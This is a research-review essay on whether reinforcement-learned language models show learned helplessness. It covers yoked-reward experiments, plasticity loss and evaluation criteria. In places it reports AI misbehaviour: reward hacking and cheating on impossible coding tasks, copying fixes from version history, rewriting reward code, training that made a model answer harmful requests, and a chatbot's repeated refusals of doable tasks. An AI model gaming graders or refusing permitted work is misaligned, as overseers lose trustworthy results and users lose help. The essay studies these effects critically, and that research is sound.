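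This can be seen in a much simpler model, in which a dog considers two possibilities. Either jumping ends the shock 90% of the time, or it makes no difference and the shock ends 10% of the time anyway. If the dog stays put, the shock ends 10% of the time in both cases. Relief is worth 1, and the effort of a jump subtracts 0.05. Before subtracting the effort, the expected benefit of jumping over staying put is 0.8 times the probability the dog assigns to jumping working. Each time the shock ends after a jump, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that jumping works by 9.

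| | Untreated dog: belief | Untreated dog: benefit | After inescapable shock: belief | After inescapable shock: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0.40 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| After one successful jump | 90% | 0.72 | 4.3% | 0.035 |
| After two successful jumps | 98.8% | 0.79 | 28.9% | 0.23 |

In the model, the untreated dog jumps at once. The other dog expects jumping to bring less benefit than the effort it takes, so it stays put. Staying put has the same result whether or not jumping works, so the dog never finds out that it is wrong. One accidental success is not enough to make it jump again, as with the dogs that escaped once and then gave up. A second success would be enough, which is why dragging a dog across the box can cure it. The model doesn't include forgetting, so it can't explain why the effect fades within two days.

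Neither GRPO nor PPO estimates controllability. If a policy always solves one prompt, and a second prompt gives a reward of 1 for any answer, both algorithms receive the same rewards for the two prompts. The policy controls the outcome only in the first.

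## Language models trained with and without control over their rewards

Church's objection to yoked experiments with animals depends on the two members of a pair being different individuals. Researchers can copy a language model exactly, so both members of a pair start out identical. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, used such copies to test whether control over rewards affects a model's *plasticity*, or how fast it learns from further training.

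*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already applied yoking to machine learning. One agent played Atari games while a second agent with the same architecture trained on the first one's data. The second agent generally failed to learn the games, and the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. That experiment measured learning during the yoking, whereas Schulz measured how well the models learned something new afterwards.

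### Two copies with the same rewards

Schulz used Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and trained only 37.7 million of its parameters, in the last four of its 28 layers. The task was a text game in which the model answers A or B on each of two turns, so a play produces AA, AB, BA or BB. Before the experiment, Schulz used 128 supervised updates to train the model to answer BA in this game and AB in a second game.

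Pairs of copies then trained on the first game for 64 updates, with eight plays in each update. The *contingent* copy received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after answering BA, and with probability 0.1 after any other sequence. The *yoked* copy received the contingent copy's rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. Both used REINFORCE, and the baseline for each play was the average reward of the other seven plays in the update. Every update also included a supervised step towards AB in the second game, and this step was the same for all copies.

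Each copy also received a penalty of 0.2 whenever its first answer was B, to represent the effort of pressing a panel in the dog experiments. For the contingent copy, BA was still the best choice, worth 0.7 on average after the penalty, while no other sequence was worth more than 0.1. The yoked copy could not affect its rewards, so it could learn only to avoid the penalty.

Across eight pairs, each type of copy played the game 4,096 times in total. The contingent copies answered BA 4,039 times and AA 23 times, while the yoked copies answered BA 634 times and AA 2,369 times. In the 1967 experiment, Seligman and Maier saw a similar change in their yoked dogs, which typically stopped pressing the useless panels after about 30 of the 64 shocks.

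### Learning a new game

After the 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights. The new prompts contained no record of the first game, and Schulz reset the Adam optimizer. Schulz also rescaled the weights without changing any model's outputs, because differences in scale between layers can affect how fast a network trains.

The new game used the tokens X and Y instead of A and B. Each copy learned each of the four possible sequences in a separate run of 32 updates, with the same reward probabilities and cost as before. Schulz measured performance as expected reward minus expected cost, calculated directly from the answer probabilities so that random sampling did not affect the measurement. A copy's gain was its average performance after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, minus its performance before the first update.

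The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked copies (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where 100 points is a reward of 1. The difference was positive in all eight pairs. For scale, choosing evenly among the four sequences would earn 20 points, and always giving the right one would earn 70 or 90, depending on whether it began with the penalized answer. Both types of copy came close to the maximum after 16 updates, so they differed in how fast they learned, not in what they could eventually learn.

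The contingent copies had the largest advantage, 5.39 points, on the sequence corresponding to BA, which they had practised. But they also learned the equivalents of AA and BB faster. They started the test 2.36 and 0.88 points less likely than their twins to give these sequences, and after four updates were 9.66 and 12.21 points more likely to give them.

Schulz repeated the experiment with eight newly trained starting models and found an average advantage of 3.02 points, positive for all eight. For the equivalent of AB, the advantage was only 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero, although it had been at least 3.27 points for every sequence in the first eight pairs. All the copies had practised AB in the second game, which may have left little to learn. With four starting versions of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the average advantage was 3.90 points.

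### Benefit from control or harm without it

The gap between the twins could mean that control helped one copy or that the lack of it harmed the other. Schulz therefore trained *reference* copies, which received the supervised updates on the second game but did not learn from rewards. The table compares the three types of copy across the eight new starting models.

| Comparison | Difference in gain, points | 95% interval | Starting models with a positive difference |
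|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 | 8 of 8 |
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 | 8 of 8 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 | 6 of 8 |

The yoked copies learned at least about as fast as the reference copies, so the uncontrollable rewards did not do much harm. The gap between the twins is therefore mostly a benefit of control.

Two features of the comparison make it harder to interpret. The yoked copies also learned to avoid the cost, which may have helped them enough to hide some harm caused by the uninformative rewards. The reference copies spent 64 updates practising AB in the second game, with nothing to maintain BA in the first. If this made them slower learners, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of control.

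Control also changed what the copies practised. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained another set of copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers, in the same order but without the rewards. These imitating copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, or 88% of the contingent copies' advantage. Most of the benefit in this experiment could therefore come from practising one sequence consistently, whatever led the model to practise it.

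### Identical answers with different rewards

Experiment 2 removed the difference in practice between the two copies of a pair by training both on the same answers in the same order. Schulz wrote these answers in advance. In every batch of eight, exactly two answers were BA and exactly two earned a reward of 1. The contingent copy's rewards always went to the two BA answers, while the other copy's went to two answers chosen at random. Answering B was not penalized.

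The new task differed more from the old one than it did in Experiment 1. It required three answers in a row, each chosen from three options, in a different format. The training was also supervised, so the copies learned from the correct sequence rather than from rewards. Schulz measured the average probability of giving the whole sequence correctly over the first eight updates, minus the probability before training.

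The contingent copies gained 8.67 percentage points more than their twins (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. So how rewards were matched to answers affected later learning, even when the answers and the number of rewards were the same. The difference is larger than in Experiment 1, but the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so this doesn't show a larger effect.

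The contingent copies also started the test 2.92 points ahead. Schulz subtracted this head start, but the head start could still have inflated the gain. A small increase in an answer's logit raises its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), so the same increase would add 1.7 times as much for a copy that started at 7% as for one that started at 4%.

All 16 pairs started from the same model, so the narrow interval reflects variation between training schedules, not between models. Experiment 2 also compared the two types of copy only with each other, so its result can't show whether rewards that followed the answers helped or random rewards did harm.

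### Forecasting learning speed from the weights

For Experiment 1, Schulz could predict which twin would learn faster before the test began. The method uses each copy's *Jacobian*, J, a matrix that describes how its outputs change when its weights change slightly. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and η is the step size, an ordinary gradient step changes the weights by −ηJᵀg. To a first approximation, the outputs then change by

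−η J Jᵀ g

Two copies that give the same answers and have the same g can therefore respond differently to the same training, because their Jacobians can differ. Schulz used each copy's starting answers and Jacobian to simulate the 32 updates of the test. The simulation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the four sequences, and the measured advantages were 3.27 to 5.39.

Schulz then gave both twins in the simulation the original starting model's Jacobian but kept each twin's own starting answers. The predicted advantage nearly disappeared, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed the advantage. So in the simulation, the advantage came from how the twins responded to training, not from their starting answers. These results don't explain how the earlier rewards changed the Jacobian.

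The matrix JJᵀ, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, also appears in research on plasticity loss, in which networks become hard to train. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found that several independent causes of plasticity loss produce similar defects in this matrix, and that these defects predict trouble in later training.

A test of a model's current answers can miss such differences. For two of the four sequences in Experiment 1, the copies that started behind learned faster. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the pretrained model with the lowest validation loss did not always perform best after further training. Stronger weight decay during pretraining improved plasticity.

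### Control or consistent updates

REINFORCE, like GRPO and PPO, does not estimate controllability, so control over rewards must affect the model by changing its updates. One obvious change is that the updates push in a consistent direction. Schulz leaves open whether consistent updates would be enough without control.

In Experiment 2, a rewarded answer had an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = +0.86, and an unrewarded answer had one of 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Every batch therefore pushed the contingent copy towards BA and away from the other sequences. In the other copy, each answer had a one-in-four chance of a reward, so its advantage averaged zero and the pushes tended to cancel. The distance covered by random steps grows only with about the square root of their number, so 64 steps in a consistent direction would move the weights about eight times as far as 64 random steps of the same length. The contingent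 copies may have learned faster simply because consistent training had changed them more.

The imitation copies in Experiment 1 support this explanation, since they had no control over any reward but gained nearly as much as the contingent copies. Rewards also contributed directly to at most about seven of each contingent copy's 64 updates, on average. The contingent copies gave only 57 answers other than BA in 512 batches, so at least 455 batches contained only BA. In such a batch, all eight advantages multiply the same gradient and add up to zero, so the reward term cancels exactly. Perhaps a few corrections were enough to keep the contingent copies on a rule they had already learned, while the yoked copies drifted away from it.

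Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) offer a comparison from image recognition in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They trained networks on randomly labelled images, then on new images. Each image kept its random label throughout, so the networks had a fixed target to learn. Training on random labels slowed later training in some set-ups but sped it up in others, so a consistent target can help even when it is arbitrary.

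Maennel and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came only from larger weights, which can change how fast a network learns. They shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage, and some benefit remained. Schulz's rescaling instead balanced the weights between layers while preserving the model's outputs, so it could not remove an increase in the weights' overall size. Larger weights could therefore explain why the contingent copies learned faster.

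An experiment could separate control from consistency by changing the rewarded sequence from batch to batch. The rewards would still depend on the answers within each batch, but the updates would cancel over the whole run. If a copy trained this way learned no faster than a yoked copy, consistency would be the better explanation.

### Comparison with the animal experiments

The table sets Experiment 1 beside the dog experiment of 1967.

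| | Dogs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a comparison | Different individuals | Identical copies |
| Outcomes | Shocks of the same average length | The same rewards in the same order |
| Cost of acting | Effort of pressing a panel | 0.2 for answering B first |
| Behaviour without control | Stopped pressing | Mostly avoided the cost |
| Carried into the test | The whole animal, a day later | Only the weights |
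| Later learning with control | Same as untreated dogs | Faster than reference copies |
| Later learning without control | Much worse than untreated dogs | About the same as reference copies |

In the last two rows, the group that differed from the untreated group was the one without control among the dogs, but the one with control among the models. The original theory of learned helplessness attributes the dogs' difference to what subjects learn when they lack control, so it fits the models poorly.

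The models' results are closer to the revised theory, in which subjects learn from having control. But the resemblance is limited, because the models received no shocks and have no counterpart to the stress response that control inhibits in Baratta and colleagues' rats. The revised theory also predicts that animals without control will do worse than unshocked ones. Schulz suggests that the models' gain is a separate effect of control that comes from reward learning itself.

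Seligman and Maier raised a similar possibility in 1967, asking whether a dog that had learned to escape shock by jumping would then learn more quickly to avoid it by pressing a panel. Immunization is also an advantage from earlier control, but it appears only when inescapable shocks follow. An immunization experiment with models would give some copies control, then yoke all of them before testing how fast they learn.

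Experiments with food match the models more closely than experiments with shock do. *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test* (Job, 1987) used four groups of ten rats. One group earned 980 food pellets by pressing a bar, and a yoked group received pellets at the same times whatever it did. A third group found the same number of pellets waiting in the food cup, and a fourth had no training. All the rats then had to learn to alternate between left and right turns in a maze.

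| Earlier experience | Average trials needed to learn |
|---|---|
| Earned food | 41.2 |
| No training | 52.9 |
| Food waiting in the cup | 58.6 |
| Yoked food | 65.2 |

The yoked rats learned significantly more slowly than the untrained rats, a kind of harm the models did not show. The rats that had earned food learned faster than the untrained rats by almost the same margin, but that difference was not significant. But the yoked rats were not significantly slower than the rats that had found their food waiting, which had spent time in the same box with the same amount of food. Compared with that group, the benefit of control looks larger than the harm from lacking it, as in the models.

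Other experiments with food have conflicting results. Job lists studies in which uncontrollable food slowed later learning, had no effect or sped it up. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974) responded to the pigeon experiment by Engberg and colleagues in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking*. They found that earlier training barely affected how pigeons acquired key-pecking, and they attributed later differences to competing habits rather than to a general lesson about control.

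A test that is too hard can also hide harm. In one experiment from *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats had to jump up to escape shock, and those with no earlier shocks failed just as those with earlier inescapable shocks did. When the task was to press a bar three times, rats with no earlier shocks escaped well, and those with earlier inescapable shocks did worse. The test's difficulty probably doesn't explain why Schulz's experiment found no harm, because copies without control learned the new game within 16 updates, so the test could have shown slower learning.

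### Changing targets and the loss of plasticity

Research on neural networks gave Schulz another reason to expect harm in the yoked copies. Networks can lose plasticity when the answers they must learn keep changing, and a yoked copy's rewards favour different answers from one batch to the next.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. With Adam's default settings, the network soon failed at a task that a new network could solve perfectly. Each label change suddenly made the gradients larger, and Adam's record of their size adjusted too slowly, so the updates became too large and left most of the network's units inactive. Different Adam settings prevented this.

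Networks can also lose plasticity without such a breakdown. Lyle and colleagues trained networks by reinforcement learning and regularly tested copies on new targets. Later copies learned more slowly, but their learning curves did not level off at a worse value. Schulz's twins also differed in speed. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found plasticity loss across many network types, settings and rates of change, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) argues that tests with abrupt changes may exaggerate the problem.

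Random rewards may do less damage than changing labels because they never give the model a target to learn and then overwrite. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on changing targets with one whose weights moved by random steps of the same length. The trained network became harder to adjust to new targets, and learning from one input began to interfere with learning from another. The random steps produced much less of the first effect and none of the second. Much of the movement in a yoked copy's updates is noise, but the updates still depend on its answers and costs.

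The short training may also explain why the yoked copies did so well. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn. After each full cycle, they measured how fast a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. They reset the optimizer before each language, as Schulz did before the test, so the loss of plasticity came from the weights.

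In the larger models, early training on the other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn, and the loss of plasticity appeared only later. In the 83-million-parameter model, the decline began after seven cycles, or about 534,000 updates, whereas Schulz's copies made only 64 updates. They could have been in an early phase in which consistent training helps and random rewards have not yet done harm. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found losses when they mixed the languages throughout training, so loss of plasticity does not require an abrupt change of task.

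Schulz trained only part of the weights of two small models and rewarded a rule that the models already knew, so the experiments do not show how control affects ordinary post-training. Schulz nevertheless hypothesizes that if a grader's scores depend partly on chance, training on them may slow the model's later learning as well as its progress on the current task. To test this, developers could repeat a real training run with the rewards shuffled on a larger share of prompts each time, then measure how fast each resulting model learns something new.

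## Giving up, guessing and taking shortcuts

In the yoked experiments, language models without control over their rewards mostly stopped giving the answer that carried a penalty. This was the best policy available to them, so although it resembles giving up, it differs from helplessness, in which a subject stops acting even though acting would help.

Suppose a model answers 30% of some kind of question correctly, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for saying "I can't do this". The reward does distinguish between the actions, since declining averages 0.5 and trying averages 0.3, so policy-gradient training will teach the model to decline. If the developers then cut the reward for declining to 0, trying has the higher average reward, and a model that still declines is behaving as the helpless dogs did.

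Even this would not establish helplessness, because a policy can also get stuck when it makes too few attempts to learn from. If it declines 99.9% of the time, about 99% of groups of eight contain no attempt, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Showing helplessness also requires showing that the model was previously trained with rewards that did not depend on its actions, and that an otherwise identical copy without that training starts trying sooner.

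### Refusals as "learned incapacity"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) uses the idea of learned helplessness to describe a chatbot's refusals. The evidence is a single 86-turn conversation with one model. Lee sorted the replies into normal performance, refusals of tasks that the model could in principle do, and remarks by the model about its own role and limits. The model readily analysed outside companies, even fictional ones. When asked about its own provider, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents.

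Lee suggests that RLHF produced this pattern by giving low rewards to answers on sensitive subjects. Lee writes the tendency to refuse as σ(β(A − C)), where σ is the sigmoid function, A is the pressure from safety rules, C is the model's competence at the task and β sets how sharply refusals respond to the gap. Lee infers both A and C from the conversation itself, so the formula describes the refusals but does not explain them.

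One conversation can't show the cause either. The refusals might come from RLHF, supervised training, hidden instructions from the provider, or earlier refusals in the same conversation, which a language model tends to continue. The model may also have lacked the documents. Separating these possibilities would require fresh conversations and a copy of the model from before RLHF. Lee makes no causal claim. If RLHF is the cause, the model isn't helpless, because refusing earned more reward than answering.

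A later training experiment comes closer to the test because it rewarded the model for complying. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in their ordinary form. Within 60 steps, the share of new rewritten requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%, while the share for ordinary requests barely changed.

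Some of the models had first learned a written set of rules, including one against helping with harm. They changed more slowly than the others, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often. So the reward changed whether these models refused, despite the rules. But the original model already complied occasionally, which gave training some compliance to reinforce. A model that never complied might have kept refusing, however large the reward for complying.

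### Agents stuck among punishing outcomes

The agents in Shahid's *The Agency Circuit* (2026) seem to fit the description of helplessness better. They had to learn by trial and error to cross a 20-by-20 grid and reach a goal worth 10 points. Every move inside a 5-by-5 trap in the middle carried an extra penalty. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, so they did not use policy gradients. An ordinary agent almost never reached the goal, and neither did one with an added reward for curiosity. Once in the trap, both stayed there for nearly the whole episode.

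Leaving the trap would have increased an agent's reward. The penalty for each move inside it was 0.1 according to the text and 2 according to a figure, but only 0.01 outside. "Inaction" describes the agents' behavior loosely, because their only actions were moves in four directions and the example path shows a repetitive loop. The agents could also escape the punishment from the start by walking out, whereas the yoked dogs could do nothing to end a shock. Shahid compared the agents with agents of other designs but not with identical agents trained without the trap, so the trap may not have caused their failure. Poor exploration and badly estimated values could produce the same loops.

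Shahid's remedy is a module that predicts punishment and makes the agent move at random when the prediction is high. Agents with the module escaped and usually reached the goal, which Shahid attributes to a restored belief that actions matter. But the module has information about the trap's location, and it acts at most once every 11 steps, while the ordinary agent already moved at random about once every ten. It is hard to see why so few extra random moves should help so much, and the success does not show that agents without the module failed because they lacked a sense of control.

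The closest thing to giving up in policy-gradient training of a language model is a run described in the book *What Broke & Why*. A model with 14 billion parameters was trained with GRPO on about 280 real software bugs, with a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. It almost never fixed a bug. In 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. *What Broke & Why* interprets this as the model retreating from a task it couldn't do.

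The reward did not favor giving up, since a four-token answer and a long failed attempt both earn 0. A group of eight failures produces no update, so the collapse to short answers must have come from the few groups with a success, or from the way the algorithm handled them. In the next run, the author added a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which leaves out tokens with high covariance, and the model did not collapse. A later version stayed stable for 146 steps with full-length outputs, although only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. By then the reward included partial credit for activity such as running commands, which may itself have kept the outputs long.

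Scarce rewards alone therefore did not make the model stop. Before calling the collapsed model helpless, one would have to test whether it also stops on bugs it was able to fix before training. Even if it did, a model that replies to everything with four tokens is more likely broken than discouraged. Wang and colleagues found template collapse in agents, meaning that their reasoning no longer depended on the prompt. This isn't giving up either, because those agents kept reasoning and acting.

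### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The usual reward for correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, and guessing earns more whenever the guess is right. The table shows the average REINFORCE update to the three logits, with a step size of 1, for a policy that answers a question correctly with probability 0.3, answers wrongly with probability 0.5, and says "I don't know" with probability 0.2.

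| Reward for "I don't know" | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | +0.18 | −0.20 | +0.02 |

With the usual reward, training makes the model less likely to admit ignorance on every question it sometimes gets right. On a question it never gets right, the rewards are all 0, so they don't make an admission more or less likely. This reward therefore never favours admitting ignorance. If an admission gets a reward of *a*, it has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below *a*. In the example, 37.5% of the attempts are right, so a reward of 0.5 for admitting ignorance is enough.

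In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then asked them questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a missing quantity. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

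They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by removing information from the originals or making it vague. The table compares the two kinds of training. Its refusal figures come from UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
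|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The models' habit of refusing carried over to factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B went from refusing 1% of unanswerable questions to refusing 94%. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. With a smaller share, it probably said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, the same problem that arises when a model can't find the right answer.

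The AMC23 column suggests that learning to refuse lowers accuracy on answerable problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Some of that loss may come from faulty training labels. In a manual check by two authors, about 13% of a sample of o3-mini's problems did not meet the standard for unanswerable problems. Training would have rewarded the model for refusing any solvable problem mislabeled as unanswerable.

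Another way to set the balance is to adjust the size of a separate reward for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives models this reward and reports that a moderate one can cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

This lasting change is close to the opposite of helplessness. The models kept trying even when they could not succeed, because training had sometimes rewarded them for trying but never for stopping.

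### Exploits when honest work earns nothing

If every honest attempt at a task fails, only an answer that tricks the grader can earn a reward. Suppose a model tries such an exploit 1% of the time. If honest attempts never succeed, the average push on the exploit's logit is +0.0099, and every other answer's logit gets a negative push. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the exploit gets +0.0049, while the honest solution gets +0.245, fifty times as much. GRPO gives extra weight to a lone success, so it reinforces a rare exploit even more strongly.

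In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks whose graders it could trick. They then tested it on tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where a program can pass only by cheating because the tests contradict the instructions. The share of cheating answers rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on another. Rewarding the models for following their written rules during the same training did not reduce the cheating. Since the impossible tasks were used only for testing, the result shows that a model learns to cheat when training rewards cheating, but not that hopeless tasks teach cheating faster than solvable ones.

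Several benchmarks measure how trained models respond to difficulty. *ImpossibleBench* found that leading models often cheat on its tasks, and that stronger models generally cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made the honest solution harder and left the exploit unchanged. Every model then used exploits more often, including models that never used one on the standard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same trend for most models in three puzzle games. Because these benchmarks test models only after training, they can't show which rewards taught the models to cheat.

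Developers also train on hopeless tasks by accident. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a sample of 512 tasks to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of software bugs whose hidden tests decide the reward. Among the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had failed in all eight of its initial attempts, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes, for instance because the tests called a function that the task description never named. Among the tasks that the model sometimes solved, 20% had tests that rejected correct fixes.

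The hopeless tasks had little effect on GRPO training. Those with faulty tests supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups whose rewards differed. When one of these tasks produced a reward, that reward could be misleading. For one task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the description asked and earned nothing, while the only rewarded attempt added a feature nobody had requested.

Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved mattered more, because they produced about a fifth of the groups in which attempts received different rewards. One task required a warning message without specifying the words, but its tests accepted only the exact sentence from the original software. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence were rewarded. This resembles an exploit, since remembering the published code earned more reward than following the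 instructions, though the model may not have intended any trick.

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Replacing only the tasks that were never solved gave no gain on average. The audited set differed from the original in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues can't say which change helped.

The same collection of training tasks can contain both broken tasks and easy exploits. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a group of cooperating agents, lists open training sets with empty problem statements or missing programs. It also reports that SWE-Gym exposed the original fix through the code's version history, so an agent could copy the answer to a bug it couldn't solve.

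A model can also keep using a learned shortcut where it earns no reward. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Sixty contained memorized sample answers or a constant guess, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. All 700 came from the trained model, so the count does not show whether training made such programs more common.

To isolate the effect of hopeless tasks, one would train two identical copies of a model on tasks with the same exploit, giving one copy tasks it can solve honestly and the other tasks it can't, and then measure cheating on new tasks that both can solve. Neither Khursheed and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison.

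*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that GRPO made no progress on programming tasks that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved. The model learned them almost completely when it was first given partial credit for each test passed, then the usual all-or-nothing reward. A related experiment could test for helplessness by giving the same partial credit to a copy of the model that had first spent a long time failing. This would show whether the failures themselves had done lasting harm.

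### The evidence needed to call a model helpless

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose three criteria that a study must meet to support the claim that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process. They apply these criteria to 43 published studies.

The *cause criterion* requires a study to compare the machine with an identical copy that did not go through the same history. The study must also establish whether an ability or a disposition changed, and whether the change survives in a fresh conversation. The *alternatives criterion* requires evidence against every explanation that involves no process shared with people, such as a faulty questionnaire or general damage to the model. The *correspondence criterion* requires results that match one theory of the human process and contradict its rivals. Silencing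 the prefrontal cortex in rats produced such results for learned helplessness, because the original and revised theories predicted different outcomes.

For language models, the hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that the model is imitating its training text, which includes accounts of how people behave after trauma or repeated failure and the questionnaires psychologists use to measure these effects. This explanation does not apply to rats or to Shahid's agents, which did not learn from such text.

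Schulz and Scheuber demonstrate the problem with a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories about traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a plausible continuation of the text, since both would produce the same answers.

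When training has changed a model's weights, there is no short text from which to make such a prediction, so Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*, the model from before training with the training history described in its prompt. If the copy gives up after being told that its earlier attempts all failed, then giving up after real failures could also be imitation. If it carries on, and it can use such descriptions in other tasks, then the training had an effect that the description did not. Even then, rewards might have strengthened a character that the model had learned from its training text, and checking for this needs a separate test.

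The table shows how the 43 studies fared.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Two language models rated the studies, and no person checked their ratings. The models agreed on the overall classification of 41 studies, but less well on the alternatives criterion. Schulz also ran the yoked experiments, which are among the 43. The audit classes the result of those experiments as untested against imitation because they included no told copy.

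By these standards, the cases above give little support for the word "helpless". Lee's conversation has no comparison copy, and Shahid's agents were not compared with identical agents that avoided the trap. The audit found only two studies that changed a language model purely through the consequences of its actions. One was the yoked study, which found a difference in learning speed. In the other, models trained on tasks with exploitable rewards occasionally went on to rewrite a mock-up of the code that computed their reward.

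Neither made a model stop trying, and none of the 43 studies shows a language model that learned to give up from uninformative rewards and still gave up when trying would have been rewarded. An experiment could test for this by giving two identical copies of a model the same rewards, but letting only one copy's actions affect them. It would then give both copies a task they could solve before and measure how often each attempts it. A third copy, told that it has no control over its rewards, would help check for imitation.
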